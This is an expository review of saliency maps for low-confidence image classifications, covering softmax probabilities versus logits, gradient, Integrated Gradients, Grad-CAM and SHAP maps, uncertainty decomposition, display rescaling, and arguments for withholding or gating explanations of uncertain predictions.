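# Saliency maps for uncertain image classifications, and how to explain the uncertainty

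## Saliency maps, class probabilities and kinds of uncertainty

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that marks the pixels that count towards an image classifier's output for one class. Developers use these maps to find faults in a network, and a map could also show a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a grey animal in snow a probability of 0.41 for "wolf", 0.38 for "husky", and 0.21 for all other classes combined. The software reports "wolf", the most probable class, and lays a heatmap for "wolf" over the photograph. A viewer may also want to know why the model is unsure, but the software computed the heatmap to show what counts towards "wolf". Near a tie, the heatmap can mislead, because the muzzle that raises the score for "wolf" may raise the score for "husky" just as much. Researchers disagree about what to show a viewer in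 such a case, and about whether to show a map at all.

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* contains a real case of this kind. VGG-16, a network that distinguishes 1,000 classes, labelled a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two of the maps for "greyhound" highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while another, made with Grad-CAM, highlighted only the book. Maps can also be confusing when the probability is higher, as in the chapter's example of an octopus that the network labelled "eel" with a probability of 70%. The chapter's three photographs are too few to show whether low probability makes maps more confusing.

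### From logits to probabilities

A classification network ends in one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. For a class $c$ with logit $S_c$,

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

If the third class in the example is "coyote", logits of 2.08, 2.00 and 1.41 give the probabilities 0.41, 0.38 and 0.21, and so do logits of 12.08, 12.00 and 11.41. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a probability of 0.41 can come from high scores for all three animals or low scores for all three.

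The probability of "wolf" can also rise while its logit stays the same, if the logit of "husky" falls. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for using logits when they generated artificial images typical of a class. An optimiser can maximise a class's probability by suppressing the other classes. Their saliency maps use the logit too.

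The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it ranks first, here 0.41. A prediction is low-confidence when this probability is low, whatever the cause. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) note in *JUCAL* that modern networks often output poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that they differ from the actual share of correct answers, and that softmax outputs tend to stay overconfident for inputs far from the training data.

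### How the main class maps work

A class map is a saliency map for one chosen class. The oldest common method, from Simonyan and colleagues, uses the gradient. For each pixel, it computes how fast the class logit would change if the pixel changed slightly, then plots the size of that derivative, taking the largest value across the colour channels. This requires one backward pass through the network. The plot shows only magnitudes, so a map for the class "wolf" doesn't distinguish pixels whose brightening would raise the wolf logit from those whose brightening would lower it.

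Gradients have a known blind spot, for which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, offer a one-variable example. Take a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives $x$ no importance, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 is what took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image $x$ with a neutral baseline $x'$, usually a black image. The method moves from baseline to image in a straight line, accumulates the gradients along the way, and multiplies by how much each pixel changed:

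$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The contributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If $F$ is the probability of "wolf" and the black image scores about zero, the pixel contributions in the example sum to about 0.41. Some software applies the same method to the logit, so the contributions sum to a difference in logits instead. Two maps with the same name can therefore show contributions to different quantities.

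Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which computes its map at the last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. That layer produces a stack of small grids (feature maps), each recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class logit with respect to each grid, averages it over the grid to get one weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for VGG-16), and the software stretches it over the image. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained one map confined to the cat and another confined to the dog. The wolf-or-husky photograph is harder because the evidence for both classes is on one animal.

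Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the final score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels, using its own redistribution rules instead of ordinary gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the method can give different maps for two networks that have identical outputs on every input.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The players here are the $n$ input features, which together form the set $N$, and $g(S)$ is the expected class score when only the features in a subset $S$ are fixed at their actual values. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the share of feature $q$ as

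$$\phi_q = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{q\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(g(S \cup \{q\}) - g(S)\bigr),$$

which is the average change in score when $q$ joins, over all orders in which the features could join. A 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels and an astronomical number of orders, so practical versions resort to sampling.

These methods can give different answers even for a trivial function with no uncertainty. For the minimum of two inputs, with baselines of 0 and actual values of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the smaller input, whereas the Shapley rule splits it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

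### One average, two causes

Confidence ignores how the remaining probability is spread. Predictive entropy takes it into account:

$$H = -\sum_c P_c \log_2 P_c.$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. If "coyote" has all of the remaining 0.21 probability, the entropy of the wolf prediction is about 1.5 bits. If 998 other classes share the 0.21 equally, the entropy is about 3.6 bits. The confidence is 0.41 in both cases.

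Neither number shows the source of the uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training data would not remove it. For example, the animal may be so far away and blurred that an expert could not identify it either. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, perhaps because its training set contained few huskies in snow. Predictive entropy is high in both cases, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that entropy alone cannot distinguish the two.

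To separate the kinds of uncertainty, researchers usually look at several models. A deep ensemble is a set of networks, commonly five, that start training from different random weights. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with less computation by running one network on the same image many times with random units switched off. The survey rates it below deep ensembles because the variants it produces stay close to a single solution and so tend to understate epistemic uncertainty.

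Two ensembles of two models each, choosing between wolf and husky, show the idea:

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| First model (wolf / husky) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / 0 |
| Second model (wolf / husky) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 |
| Average | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the models | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Difference | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Heiss and colleagues compare ensemble A to several doctors who each feel too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and ensemble B to several doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. A patient would act differently in the two cases, though the average opinion is the same. The usual split starts with the entropy of the averaged prediction. The average entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part, and the rest is the epistemic part. The epistemic part equals the mutual information between the prediction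 and the choice of model, which is how much one would learn about the label by finding out which model is right.

Low confidence is therefore not the same as high epistemic uncertainty. Ensemble A has the lowest confidence possible with two classes but no epistemic uncertainty. Two models that give "wolf" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.61 have a higher average confidence, 0.80, but an epistemic uncertainty of 0.2 bits. Much of the evidence on whether explanations deteriorate concerns epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026), for example, measures it as the variance of a class probability across ensemble members or dropout passes (50 passes in its image experiment). A result about images with high variance may not carry over to images with a top probability of 0.41.

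The entropy split is open to dispute, because mutual information can be small when the models disagree mildly. If one model gives wolf and husky probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and another gives 0.4 and 0.6, they rank different classes first, yet the epistemic part is only 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg report this weakness for models whose outputs are diffuse but distinct, as they may be in a close call between wolf and husky. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds that mutual information is not at its maximum under complete ignorance, and favors splitting the variance for each class separately. The variance split agrees with the entropy split on ensembles A and B. Each has a total variance of 0.25, all of it aleatoric in A and all of it epistemic in B.

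A deeper objection is that the boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the modeller's choices. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), disagreement between models counts as epistemic if one of them will be used and nobody yet knows which. If their average is used as a single predictor, the same disagreement becomes part of that predictor's entropy, which is conventionally regarded as aleatoric. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. When software labels a prediction "epistemically uncertain", the label is therefore relative to a set of models and a way of using them. Some methods divide uncertainty differently, separating a lack of evidence for any class (vacuity) from strong evidence for rival classes (dissonance).

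### Explaining uncertainty, and testing explanations

An explanation can itself be uncertain. If five networks in an ensemble produce five different maps for "wolf", a researcher can report how much the importance of each pixel varies. Explaining the model's uncertainty is a different task, which starts from a measure such as predictive entropy or variance and tries to find what in the image is responsible for it. A map that divides such a measure among pixels is an uncertainty map. Zhu and colleagues draw a similar line between work that puts intervals around explanations and their own work, which uses the model's uncertainty as information for the user.

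Under certain conditions, class maps can be used to explain uncertainty. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) use a method that computes a class map for each ensemble member and treats the variance of each pixel's value across the ensemble as that pixel's contribution to the variance of the prediction. This requires a mapping method whose values depend linearly on the prediction and add up to it. They accept layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients, but exclude versions of SHAP that rely on random sampling, because the sampling adds variation unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

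Faithfulness is one property researchers look for in an explanation of either a class or an uncertainty. It is the degree to which the explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. The usual test removes the pixels that the map ranks highest, by blurring them or replacing them with a neutral value, and measures how much the output changes. If the map is faithful, this should quickly lower the class score or the uncertainty, whichever the map explains.

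The result can depend on the details of the test. In their experiments on tabular data, Mikriukov and colleagues record the change in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability), because a very confident prediction can lose much of its support while its probability hardly moves. When wolf and husky are nearly tied, removing a muzzle that supports both equally lowers both logits and may leave the probability of "wolf" almost unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more general problem. An image with missing pixels may look like nothing in the training data, and its score may fall for that reason alone. Schiller and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues that found faithfulness metrics statistically unreliable and inconsistent, and they advise against relying on faithfulness alone.

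Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. One measure, local Lipschitz continuity, is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input among nearby inputs. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to estimate it from 30 samples within a radius of 0.1. Another approach is to add noise to the input and compare the explanations before and after. For tabular data, Mikriukov and colleagues compare the rankings of features with Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of features keep their order. For images, they use structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical maps.

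A method can get a high stability score without explaining anything. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes of colour and doesn't use a classifier, would give nearly the same picture if the photograph were slightly noisy. A low score is ambiguous, because the instability may come from the classifier. If a little noise changes which pixels the network relies on, a faithful map has to change too.

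## What a saliency map computes when the predicted class has low probability

Suppose a classifier chooses between "wolf", "husky" and "cat", and all its evidence comes from three patches of a photograph. Patch S, the muzzle, adds 3 to the logits of both "wolf" and "husky". Patch A, the long legs, adds 1 to "wolf", and patch B, a curled tail, adds 0.8 to "husky". The logit of "cat" stays at 0. Softmax turns the resulting logits of 4, 3.8 and 0 into probabilities of 0.544, 0.446 and 0.010. The predictive entropy, computed with natural logarithms, is 0.737 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

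In a saliency map of the wolf logit, patch S has a score of 3, A has 1 and B has 0. The table lists these scores alongside the effect of deleting each patch on its own.

| Patch | Adds to wolf logit | Adds to husky logit | Probability of "wolf" without it | Entropy without it (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (muzzle) | 3 | 3 | 0.457 | 1.025 |
| A (legs) | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | 0.688 |
| B (tail) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.721 | 0.645 |

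Deleting B, the tail, lowers the entropy most, so by this measure the tail contributes most to the model's uncertainty. Yet it is blank on the map for "wolf". Deleting the muzzle, the brightest patch on the map, raises the entropy, because the probability of "cat" rises from 0.010 to 0.168. Deleting the legs, like deleting the tail, lowers the entropy, but "husky" then ranks first with a probability of 0.68.

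The map correctly explains the wolf logit, but it contains no information about the husky logit, so it can't show how close the two classes are. If the muzzle added 3 to the wolf logit alone, the map would look the same, but the probability of "wolf" would be 0.944.

The gap between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With two classes and a confidence of 0.98, the gap is 3.9. Here the wolf logit is only 0.2 above the husky logit, but the wolf map divides the whole wolf logit of 4 among the patches. The muzzle is the brightest patch on that map, yet it makes up a larger share of the husky logit (79%) than of the wolf logit (75%). *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the same observation about a pixel that supports both the chosen label and another one, and proposes that labels compete for each pixel.

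Many real networks add up evidence in this way, at least near the end, where they average each feature map over its grid and then apply one linear layer. *Semantic Concentration for Domain Adaptation* (Li, Xie et al., 2021) shows that in such a network the logit is, apart from a constant, the average of the values in that class's activation map over all grid cells. The addition holds for grid cells rather than for pieces of the photograph, because each cell responds to a wide area of the image. Covering the muzzle would therefore change several cells at once.

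### The gradient of a probability

If a map explains the probability of "wolf" instead of its logit, the rivals enter the calculation. Write $z_c$ for the logit of class $c$, since $S$ now stands for a patch. The logarithm of the softmax formula is

$$\log P_c = z_c - \log \sum_k \exp z_k.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to the pixels gives

$$\frac{\nabla P_c}{P_c} = \nabla z_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla z_k.$$

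Because the probabilities add up to 1, $\nabla z_c$ equals $\sum_k P_k \nabla z_c$, and the right-hand side becomes a single sum:

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_k P_k\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k).$$

The term for $k = c$ is zero. Every other term compares class $c$ with one rival, weighted by the rival's probability. A feature therefore raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than the probability-weighted average increase across all classes. *ECSEL* (2026) derives this condition for classifiers built from explicit equations. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) describes the extreme case of a feature that raises every logit equally. Its probability gradient is zero, while its logit gradient can be any size.

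We can apply the formula to the three patches by giving each one a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The gradient of the wolf probability is then 0.016 for the muzzle, 0.248 for the legs and −0.194 for the tail. The muzzle ranked first before, but its gradient is now almost zero because it separates "wolf" only from "cat", whose probability is already close to zero. The tail now appears in the map, with a negative sign.

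These figures describe small changes to the photograph as it is. Deleting the muzzle lowers the probability of "wolf" by 0.087, about five times what the gradient suggests, because "cat" becomes more probable as the muzzle is removed. Integrated Gradients takes that into account. It starts from a baseline with no patches, where each class has a probability of one third, and attributes 0.128 to the muzzle, 0.246 to the legs and −0.163 to the tail. These values sum to 0.211, the total rise in the probability of "wolf". Two maps of the same probability can therefore differ eightfold in the share they give the muzzle.

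Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, show that the probability gradient amounts to a weighted contrast. In the notation used here,

$$\nabla P_c = P_c(1 - P_c)\Bigl(\nabla z_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \alpha_k \nabla z_k\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{P_k}{1 - P_c}.$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. In the three-patch case, "husky" has a weight of 0.98, so the map compares "wolf" almost only with "husky". For the grey animal with probabilities of 0.41, 0.38 and 0.21, the weights are 0.64 for "husky" and 0.36 for "coyote". The map blends the two comparisons, so a viewer can't tell which rival a dark pixel supports. A contrast map against one named rival avoids this.

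Wang and Wang's example is a photograph of a black-footed albatross. The classifier gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221, and the ordinary Grad-CAM maps for the two species both covered the bird. Wang and Wang blurred the pixels with negative values on the albatross map, which ought to raise the albatross probability or at least not lower it much, but the probability fell below 0.05. When they repeated the blurring with a map computed from the probability, the albatross probability rose to 0.835.

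This is only one photograph, and the test favours the map computed from the probability. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) points out that all of Wang and Wang's results use the class probability as the measure, and that a map computed from the probability should obviously do better on it than one computed from the logit. The example still shows that a map can cover the right object and give a wrong idea of which parts favour which species.

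The same change works for layer-wise relevance propagation, which normally starts from only the chosen logit. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) starts instead from the derivative of the chosen probability with respect to every logit. The method therefore subtracts more for rival classes with higher probabilities. For the three patches, the starting values would be 0.248 for "wolf", −0.243 for "husky" and −0.005 for "cat".

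### Where the gradient vanishes

The factor $P_c(1 - P_c)$ implies that gradients are more likely to fail when the model is confident than when it is unsure. With two classes, the factor peaks at 0.25 when they are tied and falls to 0.0196 at a confidence of 0.98. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes how, as a result, moving an image much further from the decision boundary barely changes the softmax output once the probability exceeds about 0.99.

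Developers sometimes explain the logarithm of the probability, but its gradient has the factor $1 - P_c$, which also goes to zero as confidence approaches 1. For this reason, *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying from incomplete sets of inputs, scores its evidence with the logit. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) adds that the gradient of the training loss is close to zero for highly confident samples, so noise left over from training can easily dominate it.

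The factor scales the gradient at every pixel equally, so it doesn't change the pattern of a gradient map unless it makes the gradient so small that noise or rounding error dominates. With many classes, this could also happen at low probabilities, since a top-ranked class with a probability of 0.05 has a factor of 0.0475. At confidences of 0.41 and 0.54, however, the factor is close to its maximum.

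A probability map can also be faint, correctly, because nothing in the picture favours one likely class over another. For example, when a photograph shows only the muzzle, "wolf" and "husky" tie at 0.488 each. The factor is at its largest, but the gradient for the muzzle is still only about 0.04. The logit map for the same photograph gives the muzzle a value of 3.

Researchers disagree about whether to explain the class's probability or its logit. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, including for methods that accumulate gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the opposite. In its tests, the Grad-CAM family did better with probabilities and the path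 methods with logits, while neither output was consistently better for plain gradients. The benchmark uses networks with a planted backdoor, a trigger pattern that forces a particular output. A working trigger normally produces a confident prediction, so the results may not carry over to uncertain ones. Lerma and Lucas base their advice on mathematical arguments and a few example images. Vanishing gradients are mostly not a problem for low-confidence predictions, so there is little reason to make their exception for Grad-CAM there, and it is still unclear which output suits path methods.

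Software can apply Integrated Gradients to either logits or probabilities. According to Wang and Wang, popular explanation tools such as Captum use logits because models in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, usually end at the logits. Lerma and Lucas found that some programmers have implemented Grad-CAM on probabilities instead.

### Logits that shift together

Logit maps have a further problem, which follows from the fact that softmax depends only on differences. Choose any function $g$ of the image and add it to every logit:

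$$\tilde z_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x).$$

Adding the same function $g$ of the image to every logit leaves all probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. The gradient of each logit, however, changes from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit's gradient can have any structure without the classifier behaving differently. In the three-patch example, if $g$ is 5 when the tail is present and 0 otherwise, the wolf logit map gives the tail 5, the muzzle 3 and the legs 1. The tail, which was blank in the original map, is now the brightest patch, although it still lowers the probability of "wolf" by the same amount as before.

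Lerma and Lucas did this to a real network in a second paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They summed the activations at the top-left position of VGG19's last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. In Grad-CAM maps computed from logits, the highlighted region moved to the upper left corner of the image, whether the target class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from probabilities didn't change. Checking predictions would not reveal the alteration, and further training would not undo it, because the loss doesn't depend on the added term.

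Lerma and Lucas suggest that the same thing could happen by accident, since training does not favour one version of the logits over another, but they give no example. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients look sensible in ordinary networks when they could be arbitrary. They hypothesise that the logit of "wolf" also behaves like a rough measure of how typical the image is of wolves (formally, an unnormalised log-density of images given the class), and that its gradient is informative to the extent that this measure matches real images.

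Srinivas and Fleuret tested this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They gave one version extra training to improve the match and another extra training to worsen it. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy fell. The improved network's gradients identified unimportant pixels best, followed by the ordinary network's and then the worsened network's. The order was the same when they used each network's gradients to choose the pixels but measured accuracy only on the ordinary network, which rules out the explanation that the improved network tolerates damage better. The extra training lowered the improved network's accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

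If the hypothesis is right, a wolf logit map mostly marks where the photograph resembles a wolf. That may be close to the reason for a confident prediction, but not for an uncertain one, such as when a grey animal resembles a wolf and a husky almost equally. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves advise against using logit gradients to explain what a classifier does.

Probability maps avoid the shared shift, but the predictions don't fully determine them. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating term to the loss leaves its values almost unchanged but can greatly alter its gradient. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) choose a mapping method called FullGrad partly because its contributions add up exactly to the network's output, a property called completeness. Completeness doesn't remove the shift in a softmax classifier, because the contributions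 then add up to the shifted logit. Jeong and colleagues also write that class-specific gradients may become unreliable on unfamiliar images, but they offer this as motivation, not as a measured result.

### What rescaling hides

Before displaying a saliency map, software usually sets negative values to zero, resizes the map to match the image, and rescales it so that the highest value gets the brightest colour. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) calls normalisation and resizing a standard operation. As a result, every map has a bright spot, even when there was little to explain.

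Suppose a classifier gives each of its ten classes a probability of 0.10 for a black image, and its top class for one photograph has a probability of 0.14. Integrated Gradients, applied to that probability with the black image as baseline, distributes the difference of 0.04 among the pixels. For another photograph, whose top class has a probability of 0.98, it distributes 0.88, or 22 times as much. After rescaling, the two maps are equally bright, so a viewer cannot tell from the colours that the first map accounts for only four percentage points.

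The contributions may have a small total because they are all tiny, or because large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, as when +0.50 and −0.46 leave 0.04. In the first case, the photograph contains little that the model can use; in the second, it contains strong evidence for and against the predicted class. Rescaling hides the size of the total, and setting negative values to zero hides the cancellation.

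Zeroing negative values also removes part of the benefit of explaining a probability. The tail had a negative sign in the gradient of the wolf probability. If the software drops negative values, the legs appear at full brightness, the muzzle at 7% and the tail not at all. If it plots absolute sizes, as Simonyan and colleagues did, the tail appears at 78% brightness, and a viewer would take it for evidence of a wolf. Only a map with separate colours for positive and negative values shows the tail with its negative sign.

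Rescaling each map separately also spoils comparisons between classes. In *CAPE* (Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues, 2024), ordinary class activation maps for Siberian husky and Alaskan malamute had similar values on the same dog, and subtracting one map from the other yielded no meaningful comparison. Dividing all the maps by a single maximum would put them on one scale, but the values would still be relative and wouldn't show how much a region contributes to the prediction.

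Relabelling the scale in units of probability is also difficult, because softmax doesn't preserve sums. Suppose one half of an image has scores of 6 for "husky" and 0 for "malamute", and the other half has scores of 0 and 4. The network averages the halves to get logits of 3 and 2, which give "husky" a probability of 0.73. Converting each half to probabilities before averaging gives 0.51. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore treat the exact contribution of each region to the ordinary softmax probability as intractable, and replace the output layer with one in which the contributions add up. Their map then explains the new layer's prediction, which can differ from the original. Integrated Gradients keeps the original network, but the contributions it assigns depend on the baseline and the path.

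### Low probability and low rank

A class can rank first even with a low probability. With 1,000 classes, a probability of 0.14 may be far higher than any other. A class ranked 900th also has a low probability, but its saliency map is a different kind of map from the top-ranked class's, and findings about one don't apply to the other.

In *Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2019) tried to draw boxes around objects using a network trained only on image labels. When they computed a map for every class, the maps for the most probable classes tended to mark parts of the object, while those for the least probable classes marked the background. They argue that a class can have the lowest probability only if its weights include as little as possible of the object's distinctive parts, which leaves background such as grass, sky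 or water.

Yang and colleagues applied this by inverting the map of the least probable class. On the 1,000-class ImageNet benchmark, boxes from the inverted map alone had an error rate of 52.3%, compared with 54.2% for boxes from the top class's map. Subtracting the maps of the ten least probable classes from the top class's map reduced the error rate to 49.8%. On a set of 200 bird species, the inverted map alone did worse than the top class's map, with an error rate of 52.7% compared with 50.6%. The background effect can therefore be used to locate objects, but how well it works depends on the data.

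Yang and colleagues sorted classes by rank within an image and did not compare images by confidence, so none of this implies that the map for a first-ranked class marks more of the background when its probability falls. They found that the top map sometimes marks common background too, such as trees around a bird, but they don't connect this with uncertainty.

Maps for classes ranked just below the top one may mark a different object or the same one. In one of Yang and colleagues' images, the map for the second-ranked class marked part of a hand, which was not the target object. Li and colleagues give the similar example of a boy in a helmet on a bike, with probabilities of 0.79 for "bike" and 0.20 for "helmet". A map for "helmet" can be sensible there because the image contains one. A second object can therefore lower confidence without making the class maps hard to read. Among the bird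 species, the high-ranking maps all marked parts of the same bird, and two species that share a beak and wings give overlapping maps.

Cai proposes a check for the lowest-ranked classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the least likely class is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, and a good map for it should avoid both animals. An edge detector would fail this check, as would any method that highlights the most prominent object regardless of the class requested.

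### Which faults belong to low confidence

A shift shared by all the logits can distort a map as much at a confidence of 0.99 as at 0.41. Rescaling the map and zeroing negative contributions also discard the same information at any confidence. These faults come from which output the map explains and how it is displayed, so a developer can avoid them by explaining a probability or a difference between logits, printing the total that the map distributes, and keeping the sign of each contribution.

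Choosing to explain a single logit leaves out the rival classes, which matters more when confidence is low. When "wolf" has a probability of 0.98 and its only rival has 0.02, their logits differ by 3.9, so there is substantial evidence favouring wolf for a map to find. When the probabilities are 0.544 and 0.446, the logits differ by only 0.2, and nearly everything that a map of one logit marks may be common to both animals.

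The small gap between the top two classes is a property of the prediction, and choosing a different output or colour scale does not remove it. If a near-tie comes from conflicting features, such as long legs and a curled tail, a signed probability map will have strong patches of both signs that show where the conflict is. If the image contains only features that the classes share, the map will be faint all over, and a viewer needs the total beside it to know that the faintness is the result and not a software fault.

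## The case for withholding saliency maps from uncertain predictions

Some researchers argue that software should not show a class map for an uncertain prediction, or should at least deal with the uncertainty first. A class map is most useful when the classifier clearly favors the class that the map explains. If the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, predictions with a confidence of 0.41 are wrong 59% of the time, so the heatmap for "wolf" would show the viewer evidence for a wrong label more often than not.

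### Explaining the uncertainty first

In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) argue for explaining why a model is uncertain before explaining its prediction. Their reasons are that saliency maps are unreliable for uncertain inputs, that uncertain predictions may be wrong, and that high uncertainty can leave a vast number of possible counterfactuals (changed versions of the input that would give a different output).

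Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues' talk slides for *Getting a CLUE* (2021) present a similar order as a practitioner's workflow. When the model is certain, the practitioner accepts the prediction and explains it with existing tools such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients. When the model is uncertain, the practitioner rejects the prediction and explains the uncertainty instead. The researchers' method for this, CLUE, looks for a small change to the input that would make the model more certain.

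If saliency maps for uncertain predictions are unreliable, that is a reason to put a warning beside them or to withhold them, depending on how unreliable they are. It is not a reason to explain the uncertainty before showing the map. The software computes the map from the same photograph and the same network either way, so explaining the uncertainty first does not make the map more reliable. At most, it helps the viewer decide how far to trust the map.

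### What the cited works tested

Wang, Joshi and colleagues make a stronger claim in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*. They write that class maps assume a confident prediction and often fail to explain inputs that have "wrong predictions with large uncertainty", because the score being explained depends on the predicted class. This could mean that the map misrepresents the class score, or that it represents the score accurately but doesn't show why the model was uncertain, as when the map of the wolf logit left out the husky's tail. Only misrepresentation is a reason to withhold the map. If the map is accurate but incomplete, the software could show it and add what is missing.

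Wang and colleagues support this claim by citing *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021), but the main experiments in that paper address a different question. Perez, Skalski and colleagues applied SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods to the predictive entropy instead of a class score, blurred the pixels that the resulting maps ranked highest, and measured how far the entropy fell. The ordinary methods did poorly, but that result concerns maps of entropy, so it is not evidence that class maps fail on wrong, uncertain predictions. Wang and colleagues also cite Ancona and colleagues (2017) for the related claim that class maps cannot show the troublesome areas of images in complex datasets.

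Ley and colleagues base their remark about unreliable maps on Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020). *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* tested whether maps reveal four kinds of fault: accidental correlations in the training data, mislabelled training examples, re-initialised weights, and images unlike the training data. In some settings, the maps for images unlike the training data looked much like those from a model that had been trained on such images, so a viewer could not have told from the map that the model had not been.

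A saliency map can look normal even when the model has learned too little to classify the image reliably, which gives some support to withholding maps from uncertain predictions. But classifiers tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar images, so some images that call for caution will not count as uncertain, and their maps would still be shown.

Zhu and colleagues give an argument that holds even if the maps are accurate. A trained model is in effect a summary of its training data, and an explanation describes the model. Where the model had few training examples, the explanation may describe it correctly and still be irrelevant to the image being classified. A developer looking for faults might still want such a map, but someone who wants to know about the animal in the photograph would learn little from it.

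### How a gate works

Mikriukov and colleagues turn this position into a procedure they call epistemic gating. The software first estimates the epistemic uncertainty $U(x)$, the variance of a class's probability across ensemble members or dropout passes. If $U(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the software generates the explanation with a method that needs little computation. Otherwise, it switches to a more thorough method that needs more computation if the application requires an explanation for every input, or defers the explanation if computing time is limited.

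Some models, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, have no built-in variance estimate that is quick to compute. For these, Mikriukov and colleagues train a separate random forest (a collection of decision trees) on the same data and use its variance instead. They warn that the gate may make mistakes where the forest's boundaries between classes differ from the original model's.

There is less evidence for switching to a more computationally intensive method than for deferral. Mikriukov and colleagues found that when uncertain samples were left out, the remaining explanations were mostly more stable. They infer from the same pattern that uncertain samples deserve a more thorough method, but don't test whether that method improves the explanations. If the classifier is unstable around an image, extra computation may only describe that instability more exactly.

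Part of the motivation for gating is to save computing time. If $m$ is the number of model runs needed to estimate the uncertainty, $d$ the number needed for one explanation and $\nu$ the share of explanations deferred, the cost relative to explaining everything is

$$q = \frac{m}{d} + (1 - \nu).$$

LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. In these experiments, it ran the classifier 5,000 times per explanation. With 50 dropout passes per input and half the explanations deferred, the number of runs falls to 0.51 of what explaining every prediction would require.

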